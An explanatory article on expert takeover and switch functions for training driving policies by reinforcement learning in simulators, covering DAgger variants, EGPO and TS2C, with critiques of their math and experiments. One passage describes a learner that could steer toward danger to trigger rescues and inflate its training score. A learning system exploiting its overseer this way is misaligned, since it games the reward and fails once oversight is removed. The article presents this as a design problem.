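# Expert takeover and switch functions in reinforcement learning for safe driving

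## The learner, the expert and the switch

In a driving lesson, the pupil drives until something is about to go wrong, and then the instructor takes the controls. Expert takeover in reinforcement learning applies this arrangement to a computer program that is learning to drive, called the learner. The expert is either a person or a driving program that already drives well. A rule called the switch function decides at every moment whether the learner or the expert controls the car, and a period in which the expert's action replaces the learner's is called a takeover. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) models its method, EGPO, on the driving school and calls the expert and the switch function together the guardian.

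The arrangement exists because a program that learns to drive by trial and error will crash while it learns, and the older alternative, copying recorded human driving, fails in a different way.

### Learning to drive from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, giving the result a numerical score, and shifting it towards the actions that scored well. For example, a car might be approaching a broken-down van in its lane. The state, $s$, is the situation at that instant, including the car's speed and heading, the van 40 metres ahead, and another car in the lane to the left. The program usually receives only part of this, as a camera image or a set of distance readings. An action, $a$, is a setting of steering, accelerator and brake for the next fraction of a second. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A half-trained policy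 might give braking for the van a probability of 0.7 and continuing to accelerate a probability of 0.3.

The reward is the score for one step. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, a paper that introduced a driving simulator of that name, reward the car at each step for its movement along the lane, with a small bonus for speed. They add 10 points for reaching the destination and subtract 5 for a crash or for leaving the road. Accelerating towards the van therefore pays slightly more than braking now and much less a few seconds later. To weigh now against later, the learner multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the usual value in this work, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action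 and following a given policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right]$$

The learner estimates Q-values from the driving it has done and makes actions with high Q-values more probable.

Researchers measure safety separately, as cost, typically one point per collision, because a single score can hide them. In the reward above, five units of forward movement cancel the 5-point penalty for a crash.

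### Why penalties and constraints still allow crashes

A learner that starts with no knowledge of driving learns about collisions by crashing, and it needs a great deal of practice. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained a reinforcement learner in a simulated town for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. It then completed 7% of its trips through traffic in the same town and hit another car about every 0.6 kilometres. A program trained to copy 14 hours of human driving completed 83%. The 7% result came from one barely tuned algorithm, and later learners do far better. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained one in the MetaDrive simulator, using distance readings instead of camera images. After a million steps, it completed 82% of trips on unfamiliar roads, but it had committed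 about 2,760 safety violations during training.

That learner already paid a penalty for each collision, subtracted from its reward. A more careful approach sets a limit $d$ on the average cost per trip and enforces it with the Lagrangian method:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta - \lambda\,(C_\theta - d)\right]$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are a trip's total reward and total cost, and $\theta$ are the policy's adjustable parameters. The method multiplies any cost above the limit by $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward. Training raises $\lambda$ while the learner's cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

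In the same comparison, the Lagrangian version of that learner still had about 1,840 violations during training. A Lagrangian version of another common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), had about 11,640, and a third constrained method had about 4,360. The reason for these violations is fairly clear from the formula. The multiplier grows only after collisions have happened, and the constraint applies to an average over trips, so nothing in it blocks the particular action that is about to cause a crash. The limit may also be loose. Peng and colleagues set $d$ to 1 for their constrained learners, which a car that collides once per trip satisfies.

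### Copying the expert, and the drift that follows

Behaviour cloning avoids crashes during training because an expert drives instead of the learner. A recorder stores pairs of states and actions, and the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from an image.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) uses reachable states to explain why problems start when the clone drives. A good driver stays within a small set of situations, roughly centred in the lane and well clear of other cars, and the recordings contain only those. When the clone makes a small error and drifts towards the kerb, it enters a state for which it has no example, so its next action is unpredictable and probably worse.

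Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the size of the problem. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's own states, and a trip lasts $T$ steps. If $J$ is the total cost of a trip, with at most one unit per step, then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

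The bound grows with $T^2$ because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps after it. With one error per thousand steps and a trip of 100 steps, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if we ignored drift, but the bound allows 10. On some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow this fast, so a better proof would not remove the square.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first and the learner clones that driving. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels every state the learner visited with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, including these labelled states, and the cycle repeats. The data now include states where the learner drifts towards the kerb, labelled with the actions that would correct the drift.

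Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space that karts can fall off. A human supplied the steering labels. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve the clone, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the learned driver no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

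The guarantee improves too, from $T^2\epsilon$ to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. On a wide empty road $u$ is small, because a competent driver recovers from a wobble within a few steps. But when the expert cannot undo a mistake, such as a swerve into oncoming traffic, $u$ can grow with $T$, and DAgger's advantage over cloning disappears in the worst case.

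DAgger also collects its data by letting a poor driver drive. In the game, a fallen kart simply reappears in the middle of the track, but a real car could crash. Zhang and Cho add that having to label every state exhausts a human expert, and that people steer badly when the car does not respond to their steering, which makes their labels less accurate.

DAgger has an optional setting in which the expert drives part of the time. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta$ and the learner with probability $1-\beta$, and $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. The choice is random, so it doesn't depend on whether the road is empty or the van is five metres ahead. A switch function instead chooses between the expert and the learner based on the situation.

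### The loop and the mixed policy

With a switch function in place, training runs through the same cycle at every time step:

1. The learner receives the state $s_t$ and proposes an action $a_t$.
2. The switch function accepts the proposal or replaces it with the expert's action.
3. The car carries out whichever action came through, and the environment moves to the next state and returns a reward and any cost.
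4. The system records the step with a flag for its source, 0 for the learner and 1 for the expert.
5. The learner updates its policy from the accumulated record.

In HACO, the method of Li, Peng and Zhou, a person sits at a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over, so the switch function is that person's judgement. HACO stores the learner's overridden action alongside the human's, so the two can be compared later, but it stores no reward. In every system, the flagged steps form what is known as a partial demonstration, which is expert driving that covers only the takeovers rather than whole trips. The takeover rate is the share of all steps that are flagged.

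The policy that actually drives during training belongs to neither party. Write $A(s)$ for the set of actions that the switch function accepts in state $s$, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi_E$ for the expert. The mixed policy is then

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A(s)] + \pi_E(a \mid s)\,F(s), \qquad F(s) = \int_{a' \notin A(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)\,da'$$

The first term keeps the learner's probability for every action that the switch accepts and sets the rest to zero. $F(s)$ is the total probability of the rejected actions, and the second term distributes it according to the expert's policy. For the half-trained policy behind the van, suppose the switch rejects accelerating, and the expert would brake with probability 0.9 and change lanes with probability 0.1. The mixed policy brakes with probability $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97$, changes lanes with probability 0.03,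 and never accelerates. The formula does not filter the expert's actions, so the mixed policy can still accelerate towards a van if the expert sometimes does.

In EGPO, $A(s)$ contains the actions that the expert would be likely enough to take. Other switches depend only on the state, not on the proposed action, so $F(s)$ is always 0 or 1 and control passes between the learner and the expert.

The mixed policy drives during training, so both the learner and the expert affect the rewards and collisions. Peng and colleagues prove a bound on training-time safety that depends on how often the expert errs. Test-time safety depends on the learner alone. A good safety record in training does not guarantee it, because the expert may have prevented the learner's mistakes.

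### Three design questions

The designer of such a system has to choose a takeover point early enough for the expert to prevent a crash but late enough that the learner still gets practice. If the expert drives all the time, the method reduces to collecting demonstrations.

The designer must also decide what the learner should take from the driving record, which now mixes two drivers. The learner could imitate the expert's steps, learn from reward on all steps regardless of who drove, or treat each takeover as evidence that its own proposed action was bad. These approaches can conflict. A high reward during a takeover is weak evidence of what the learner would have earned if left alone.

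That conflict leads to the last problem, making takeovers rarer. If the rewards of expert driving count towards the learner's score, a policy that steers for the edge of the road and triggers a rescue can score very well in training and fail as soon as the expert leaves. Training therefore has to penalize takeovers in some way. The decisions interact, since a switch that intervenes more often also changes the data and increases the learner's total penalty.

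### Simulators and the usual test

Researchers study nearly all of this in simulation. The earliest of the three common simulators is TORCS, an open-source car-racing game. Zhang and Cho repainted its tracks with highway lanes and put 40 other cars on each training track. They trained on seven tracks, tested on three, and recorded completed laps and damage per lap. TORCS has no pedestrians, junctions, cross traffic or traffic rules.

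Dosovitskiy and colleagues built CARLA to supply those. It renders city streets in varying weather, provides camera images as input, and logs each collision and each time the car strays onto the pavement or into the wrong lane. Its first release had two towns, one with 2.9 kilometres of road for training and one with 1.4 kilometres for testing. CARLA has since grown and is still widely used. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran simulations on six CARLA towns.

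When a simulator has only a few fixed towns, it is hard to tell whether a learner can drive or has memorised the map. MetaDrive generates its roads instead. It picks a random block, such as a curve, roundabout or junction, randomises features such as lane count and curvature, and attaches the block to the existing road, discarding it if the two cross. Its plain graphics let it run at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. When Li and colleagues trained learners on a single generated map, performance dropped sharply on new maps, and the gap closed as the number of training maps grew.

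The usual MetaDrive test follows from this. Peng and colleagues generate 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing, each with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. During training, each collision adds 1 to the cost. At intervals, they run the learner in the test scenes without the guardian and record the success rate (the share of trips that reach the destination) and the cost per trip. Success rate is easier to compare across scenes than total reward, because a longer road yields more reward for the same quality of driving. Comparisons between papers still need some care, because the HACO experiments use 50 scenes for training and 50 for testing.

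A driving agent's trip completion rate and its distance between collisions mean little without each other. The CARLA reinforcement learner finished 7% of its trips, but it drove almost three times as far between collisions with pedestrians as the imitation learner, which finished 83%.

Li and colleagues trained learners in MetaDrive's generated scenes and tested them on 100 traffic scenes that Waymo, the self-driving company, had recorded on real roads. Adding more generated training scenes did not improve the results there, although it had worked well on generated test roads.

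## Taking over when the expert would not have acted that way

One kind of switch has the expert take over when the learner is about to do something the expert would not do. It requires an expert whose judgement can be trusted, but no definition of danger.

### Predicting a steering difference

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho proposed in 2016, adds such a switch to DAgger. Their learner receives an image from a camera on the front of the car. It outputs a steering value between −1 and 1 and a yes-or-no decision to brake. Their expert is a hand-written controller that reads the exact positions and speeds of the other cars from the simulator. If $u$ is the learner's steering value and $u_E$ the expert's, a state counts as safe when

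$$(u - u_E)^2 \le \tau$$

They set $\tau = 0.0025$, which allows a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. After the learner had cloned some expert driving, 77.7% of the training examples fell below this threshold, leaving 22.3% for the expert.

Checking the inequality directly requires asking the expert for an action at every step. Zhang and Cho wanted a method that would also suit a human expert, so they trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the camera image whether the inequality holds. It reuses the features that the learner's network extracts and outputs a probability $p$ that the learner will steer close enough to the expert.

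The safety policy trains as an ordinary classifier. The expert first drives, so its action is on record for every frame. Comparing that action with the learner's output gives each frame a label $y$, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

which is largest for confident wrong predictions. Afterwards the safety policy runs without the expert. When it predicts a large difference, the expert gets the wheel.

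Zhang and Cho expected this to work because recognising a difficult stretch of road is easier than driving it. Even a network that could only distinguish a crowded road from an empty one would be somewhat useful. Most of the frames their safety policy marked as unsafe seemed to show other cars or the start of a sharp curve.

To reduce the number of expert queries, SafeDAgger keeps only the frames marked unsafe after each round of driving and adds them to the training data with the expert's actions. It then retrains both networks. The safety policy needs retraining because its labels describe one particular learner and go out of date as that learner improves.

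In the first test, a learner trained only by cloning the expert drove the three test tracks with its safety policy and did not fail. The expert was in control for 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. Both shares fell in later rounds, although $\tau$ stayed fixed. Zhang and Cho also saw a similar trend with a safety policy trained to predict the difference one second ahead, which is the least time a human expert would need to take hold of the wheel.

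The labels miss some dangerous frames because they ignore the brake. Suppose the learner drives straight at the broken-down van while the expert brakes in a straight line. The steering difference is zero, so the frame gets the label "safe". The safety policy may still hand control to the expert, because other cars in view often coincide with steering differences, but its training does not reward it for detecting that the learner has failed to brake.

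The classifier can also be wrong, and Zhang and Cho give no figure for its accuracy. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explains that SafeDAgger uses the classifier to end takeovers as well as to start them, so a mistaken prediction of agreement can return control to the learner after a step or two, and control then switches back and forth.

During a takeover, the expert's action is visible, so LazyDAgger can compute how far it differs from the learner's action instead of predicting the difference. It hands control back to the learner only when the difference drops below a second, lower threshold. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way, by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The full method, which also adds noise to the expert's actions, made about 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots. None of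 these tasks involves a car, but a car near a single threshold would also switch too often.

### Calling the expert only in the weakest situations

SafeDAgger's classifier has a single unsafe class, so it treats a fast right-hand bend and a slow straight alike. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020) splits that class into six, one for each combination of low or high speed with a left bend, a right bend or a straight, making seven classes with the safe one. It compares both steering and speed, with a threshold that corresponds to a difference of about 0.25° and 1 metre per second.

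Before each round, Selective SafeDAgger scores each unsafe class by how far the learner's actions are from the expert's. It then directs the expert mainly to the two classes with the highest scores. If the learner's average error in a class is small enough, the learner keeps driving even though the classifier labels the situation unsafe. In the first round, the scores were 0.694 for fast right bends, 0.321 for fast left bends and at most 0.010 for straights. Over ten rounds, more than 90% of the expert's labels came from fast bends.

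Bicer and colleagues gave Selective SafeDAgger and SafeDAgger the same 3,200 expert labels and tested both on three unseen tracks in Microsoft's AirSim simulator. The selective learner's average difference from the expert was 0.479, 0.330 and 0.325, against 0.552, 0.499 and 0.363 for SafeDAgger, which is a reduction of 13%, 34% and 10%. The result supports the idea that expert labels are more useful where the learner is weak. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the study measured distance from the expert's actions, not crashes, and the expert's rules use only the shape of the road and the car's own speed.

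The scoring can also make a rare situation look like one the learner has mastered. Slow right bends scored low in every round, which Bicer and colleagues attribute to the training track having few of them. This is a problem on roads with traffic, where most dangerous situations are rare.

### Why one threshold does not fit every road

All these methods allow the same difference from the expert's action everywhere. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue that a fixed threshold is too strict far from danger and too lenient near it. For example, a steering difference of 0.1 hardly matters on an empty road, but it may make a car scrape a wall it is driving alongside.

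Their second objection is that the learner and the expert can agree by accident. They showed this with a simulated pendulum that the learner had to hold upright. The task has only two state variables, so they could plot every state in which a rule allowed the learner to act. They tuned two rules to allow the same number of states. The states allowed by the rule based on action difference were scattered over the whole plot, including dangerous regions where the learner's untrained guess happened to match the expert's action. Matching the expert for one step in such a region doesn't show that the learner can handle the next step.

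The other rule measured the learner's uncertainty without using the expert's action. Menda and colleagues trained ten copies of the learner's network on the same data and let the learner act only where the copies gave similar outputs. The states where it could act clustered around those the expert had already labelled. On a simulated running robot, this rule also produced better learners than the action comparison for the same loss in the combined system's performance. EnsembleDAgger lets the learner act only if it passes both tests. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a driving system with a similar structure, in which the expert takes over if either the action difference or a second quantity, used to detect near-collisions, exceeds its threshold.

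Doubt indicates danger only if experts normally avoid danger, so that unfamiliar states are also the risky ones. Menda and colleagues concede that this assumption fails where the expert must often pass close to something hazardous. Driving through a narrow gap between parked cars would be an example.

### EGPO's switch

EGPO lets the tolerance vary in a different way. Its expert is itself a trained policy, so it supplies more than one recommended action: it gives a probability for every action the learner might propose. The learner's action stands if that probability is at least $\eta$, the confidence level. Otherwise the expert acts:

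$$(\hat a, \hat c) = \begin{cases} (a,\ 0) & \text{if } \pi_E(a \mid s) \ge \eta \\ (a_E,\ 1), \quad a_E \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the learner's proposal, $\hat a$ is the action the car carries out, and $\hat c$ is the takeover flag.

Unlike SafeDAgger, EGPO consults the expert at every step, which takes little effort when the expert is a program. A person cannot report probabilities, so when Peng and colleagues tried EGPO with a human expert, that person decided when to take over by pressing a paddle.

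Take a case with only one number to choose, a steering value between −1 and 1. Suppose the expert's steering follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the learner proposes a value at distance $d$ from the expert's average. Then

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{0.399}{\sigma}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Setting this equal to $\eta$ and solving for $d$ gives the distance at which takeover starts:

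$$d^* = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{0.399}{\sigma\,\eta}}$$

Let $\eta = 0.05$. Next to the broken-down van, the expert might be quite sure how to steer, with $\sigma = 0.1$. The fraction inside the logarithm is then about 80, which gives $d^* = 0.30$. If the expert would steer at 0.2 on average, the switch accepts a proposal of 0.45 and rejects one of −0.15. On a wide, empty road, the expert might have $\sigma = 0.3$. Then $d^*$ is about 0.77, and the switch accepts both proposals.

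So the switch allows larger steering differences where the expert is less certain. If $\sigma$ were the same in every state, the rule would be a fixed limit on the squared steering difference, as in SafeDAgger. For $\sigma = 0.1$, that limit would be 0.088.

Whether the extra freedom is safe depends on why the expert is uncertain. On an empty road, many steering values work equally well, so a wide spread in the expert's actions is harmless. But the spread may also be wide because the expert saw few such situations in its own training, and the switch would then give the learner more freedom just when neither driver is reliable. Menda and colleagues' rule is designed to hand control to the expert in states unfamiliar to the learner, assuming the expert can handle them. EGPO does not separately check whether its expert can.

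The main expert in these experiments, a policy trained with the Lagrangian version of PPO and extra penalties for dangerous actions, completed 86% of its test trips, with an average cost of 1.26 per trip. When Peng and colleagues used experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their trips, training became more dangerous and the learners scored lower. The researchers attributed this to "chaotic intervention signals" from an expert whose preferences were still unsettled.

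Even a good expert can assign low probability to a good action. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a cautious expert will block a learner that tries to overtake a slow car. In its experiments, EGPO's takeover rate stayed high, while the rate for the paper's own method soon dropped. In the original EGPO experiments, takeovers became less frequent as the learner improved. The two findings are compatible if EGPO's rate falls and then levels off.

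*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network to score each proposed action and uses the scores to decide when to request a takeover, rather than relying on a single distance or probability as earlier work does. Actions that go against the expert's intent get high scores.

### A probability that can exceed 1

Peng and colleagues write that $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ lies between 0 and 1. That is true when the learner chooses from a short list of actions, such as "brake" and "change lanes". But steering is continuous, so the probability of any exact value is zero. The formula instead gives a probability density, and the area under it over a range of steering values is the probability of that range. A density can exceed 1, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ this one peaks at about 4.

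The mathematics in the paper's appendix, including the proof of its safety theorem, treats the quantity as a density by integrating it over actions. The switch still works, but $\eta$ no longer means "at least a 5% chance that the expert would do this". In the steering example, the takeover distances are:

| $\eta$ | Takeover distance, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Takeover distance, $\sigma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
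| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

A hundredfold increase in $\eta$ only halves the tolerance of the more certain expert, because $\eta$ appears inside a logarithm. The tolerance also depends on the units. If a steering value of 1 stands for 40 degrees and the program measured steering in degrees instead, every density would be 40 times smaller. With $\eta = 0.05$, the first expert would then take over at a difference of 0.12 on the original scale instead of 0.30. EGPO's value of $\eta$ will therefore generally give a different tolerance with a different expert or action scale.

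Zero takeovers is the wrong target for a learner that keeps some randomness in its driving. By the same calculation, with $\eta = 0.05$, even a learner that had copied the expert's policy perfectly, including its randomness, would propose actions outside the accepted range in about 0.3% of steps for $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 1% for $\sigma = 0.3$.

### Testing the confidence level

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO with different values of $\eta$ and found that performance dropped as $\eta$ rose above 0.05. They explain that a stricter switch leaves the learner less freedom to explore. Their list of settings for EGPO omits $\eta$, so this experiment is the best guide to a workable value.

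At $\eta = 0$, the switch accepts every action, and EGPO becomes soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on. At $\eta = 1$, according to Peng and colleagues, the expert does all the driving. That would be true if the switch compared $\eta$ with a probability, since no single action is ever certain. With a density, though, the learner in the steering example would still drive whenever its steering came within 0.17 or 0.23 of the expert's average. Either the switch in their program used a rescaled quantity, or the claim describes the formula and not a measured takeover rate.

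The decline above $\eta = 0.05$ probably has more than one cause. EGPO also penalises the learner when takeovers exceed a limit, listed as 20 steps per trip of up to 1,500 steps. If that limit stays fixed, a stricter switch also means a larger penalty. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this at $\eta = 1$, where the multiplier on the penalty becomes large and damages training. Between 0.05 and 1, the same mechanism could account for some of the loss they attribute to reduced exploration. An experiment that raised the limit together with $\eta$ would separate the two causes.

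### Testing against a distance rule

Peng and colleagues also replaced the probability test with a hand-written rule, under which the expert takes over when the car is too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. They then put the trained learners through the usual MetaDrive test:

| Switch used in training | Success rate | Cost per trip | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.60 | 339 ± 11 |
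| Expert's probability | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 388 ± 10 |

Each row averages five training runs. The gap in success is large compared with the variation between runs, but the gap in cost is not. The experiment therefore shows that the probability switch produced more capable learners, but does not establish whether they were safer.

Their explanation is that nobody can write rules for every dangerous situation. This is plausible, but the table doesn't include the data needed to confirm it. If missed dangers were the problem, the distance rule should have led to more collisions during training, and the comparison only reports how the learners drove afterwards. The rule could equally have failed by making the expert take over too often. A car in the outside lane is always near the edge of the road, and a car in dense traffic is always near other vehicles. If the expert takes over in all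 these situations and the learner is penalized each time, the learner may learn to avoid traffic instead of driving in it.

The two switches also give the learner different information. A takeover under the distance rule shows only that something was close, while a takeover under EGPO means that the expert would have acted differently, which is a hint about how to drive. When Peng and colleagues removed the driving reward and kept the EGPO takeovers as the training signal, the learner still completed 79% of its test trips.

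One rule of this kind is weak evidence about rules in general. The paper gives no distance thresholds for it and no indication of whether they were tuned. The rule also does not account for speed. A gap of 10 metres closes in five seconds if the car ahead is slower by 2 metres per second, and in half a second if the difference is 20. A rule based on the time left before a collision would separate these cases, and it would not trigger a takeover when the car drives near the edge of the road at a steady heading. A fair comparison would test EGPO's switch against a rule of that sort, with thresholds tuned as carefully as $\eta$ and with missed dangers and needless takeovers counted separately.

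## Taking over when the expected outcome is worse

Suppose a slow car is ahead and the lane to the left is clear. The expert would follow at a safe distance, but the learner steers left to overtake. A switch that compares actions gives the expert control, because the expert would almost never steer left here, and the car stays in its lane. The same thing happens when the learner tries again at the next step. Xue and colleagues use this case to explain how an expert can hold a learner back without doing anything dangerous. The car never completes an overtake, so the training data contains no example of the reward for overtaking.

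Incompetent experts reject good actions, as cautious experts do, but they can also crash after taking over. Peng and colleagues tested EGPO with weaker experts, with success rates of 60% and 30%, taken from earlier stages of the main expert's training. Changing the switch function can stop the needless rejections, but it can reduce the crashes only by calling such an expert less often.

### Comparing expected returns

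Xue and colleagues' method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares outcomes instead of actions. Let $Q^E(s,a)$ be the expected return if the car takes action $a$ now and the expert drives from then on. Let $V^E(s)$ be the expected return if the expert drives from the start. The expert takes over when

$$V^E(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^E(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon$$

The left side is the return the car would lose, on average, if the learner acted for one step. The MetaDrive experiments set the threshold $\varepsilon$ to 1.2 points of return. If a metre of progress earns about one point, as in the EGPO experiments, the learner can lose about 1.2 metres of progress per step before the expert takes over.

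The values in the following table are invented to show how the rule handles the slow car:

| Situation | Expert drives throughout | Learner acts once, then the expert drives | Loss | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner moves left, lane clear | 60.0 | 59.6 | 0.4 | Learner |
| Learner moves left, fast car coming up behind in that lane | 58.0 | 46.0 | 12.0 | Expert |
| Learner is beside the slow car and accelerates | 63.0 | 62.8 | 0.2 | Learner |

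An action comparison would treat the two moves to the left alike, since the expert would make neither.

The 59.6 is the value of steering left for a fraction of a second, not of the whole overtake, because the cautious expert would presumably then drop back behind the slow car. The learner can get past the slow car because each step of the overtake lowers the expected return only slightly. Xue and colleagues write that the switch tolerates the overtake because overtaking has a high return, but $Q^E$ includes that return only if the expert would finish the manoeuvre. The learner has its own Q-network, which can learn from the resulting rewards that overtaking is worthwhile.

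The same assumption can make the switch too strict. Accelerating into a gap in traffic is safe only if the driver completes the move. If the expert would brake halfway, $Q^E$ for the learner's first step is low, so the expert takes over even though the learner could have completed the move.

The formula also averages over every action the learner might take in the current state, rather than evaluating the one it proposes. For example, a learner might drive straight ahead with probability 0.95, at no loss, and swerve with probability 0.05, at a loss of 20 points. The average loss is 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the learner keeps control even when it proposes to swerve. EGPO's switch tests the proposed action, so it could reject the swerve.

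### Estimating the expert's Q-values

TS2C has to learn $Q^E$ from driving. The expert drives for a warm-up of 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions. The noise takes the car into states that the expert would normally avoid. Without it, the data would contain almost no information about the consequences of a learner's mistakes. The noise has a variance of 0.5, which is large for controls that run from −1 to 1. No switch protects the car during this phase.

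Ten Q-networks train on this record, each from different starting weights. For every recorded step, training moves the estimate for the state and action towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The switch then calculates the loss from the ten networks' average estimate.

TS2C adds another trigger for unfamiliar states. Like EnsembleDAgger, it relies on disagreement between networks, but here they disagree about how much return to expect, not about which action to take. If $Q_i^E$ is the estimate of network $i$, the expert takes over when either of these conditions holds:

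$$\operatorname{Mean}_i\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E} Q_i^E(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi} Q_i^E(s,a)\right] > 1.2 \quad\text{or}\quad \operatorname{Var}_i\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi} Q_i^E(s,a)\right] > 2.5$$

A variance of 2.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between the networks.

The variance trigger could bring back part of the overtaking problem. A cautious expert spends little time beside slow cars, so the networks may have little data on overtaking and may disagree as soon as the learner tries it. The published algorithm trains these networks only during the warm-up, so the learner's later driving does not add to that data. Still, screenshots in the paper show a car with the TS2C switch overtaking in a situation where action comparison kept it behind the other vehicle. Performance changed little when Xue and colleagues varied the variance threshold, but using several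 networks was important.

### The return bounds

Xue and colleagues prove limits on how far the return of the mixed policy $\hat\pi$ can differ from the expert's. Write $J$ for a policy's expected discounted return. For the value-based switch,

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_E) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\beta$ is a takeover rate that gives more weight to states where the two policies differ more. The proof adds up the expected loss relative to the expert at every step. A step driven by the expert adds nothing, and a step driven by the learner adds at most $\varepsilon$. With discounting, the total is at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The appendix restates the theorem with this simpler bound, which omits the factor $1-\beta$.

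At a discount of 0.99 and the experiments' threshold of 1.2, the permitted loss is 120 points. A car moving at the EGPO learner's average speed gains about 1.5 metres per step, which gives a discounted return of roughly 150 on a long road. The theorem therefore allows the mixed policy to lose most of the expert's return.

For action comparison, Xue and colleagues analyse a switch that takes over when $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)] < \varepsilon$. It measures how likely the learner is to do what the expert would do, whereas EGPO measures how likely the expert is to do what the learner proposes. Their result is

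$$\left|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_E)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H - \varepsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $H$ is the expert's average entropy, a measure of how widely its choices are spread. The paper's main text writes this as a double inequality and misprints its middle term, putting the expert's return where the mixed policy's belongs. The appendix has the correct version.

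The entropy term has the wrong sign in both places. The proof measures the difference between the policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\left[\log \pi_E(a\mid s) - \log \pi(a\mid s)\right] = -H(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\left[\log\pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Wherever the learner keeps control, the last expectation is at least $\varepsilon$, so the divergence is at most $-H-\varepsilon$, not $H-\varepsilon$ as printed. When the expert chooses from a list of actions, $H$ cannot be negative, so the printed bound is true but looser than necessary. It can fail for steering. For example, an expert whose steering follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the correct limit on the divergence is 0.88, but the printed formula takes the square root of −0.88.

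With the sign corrected, higher expert entropy tightens the bound on the gap between the expert's return and the mixed policy's, for a given threshold. Xue and colleagues write the opposite, that an expert with higher entropy allows a larger gap.

The action bound limits the mixed policy's return from above and below, and Xue and colleagues take this to mean that a weak expert caps the quality of the training data. The value bound has no upper limit, which fits the design, since an action better than the expert's never triggers a takeover. But the action bound's cap is usually too high to matter. With a discount of 0.99 and no negative rewards, every policy's return lies between 0 and $100R_{\max}$. The action bound allows the mixed policy's return to differ from the expert's by about $14{,}000R_{\max}$ times the square root of the limit on the divergence, so it excludes nothing unless that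 limit is below about 0.00005.

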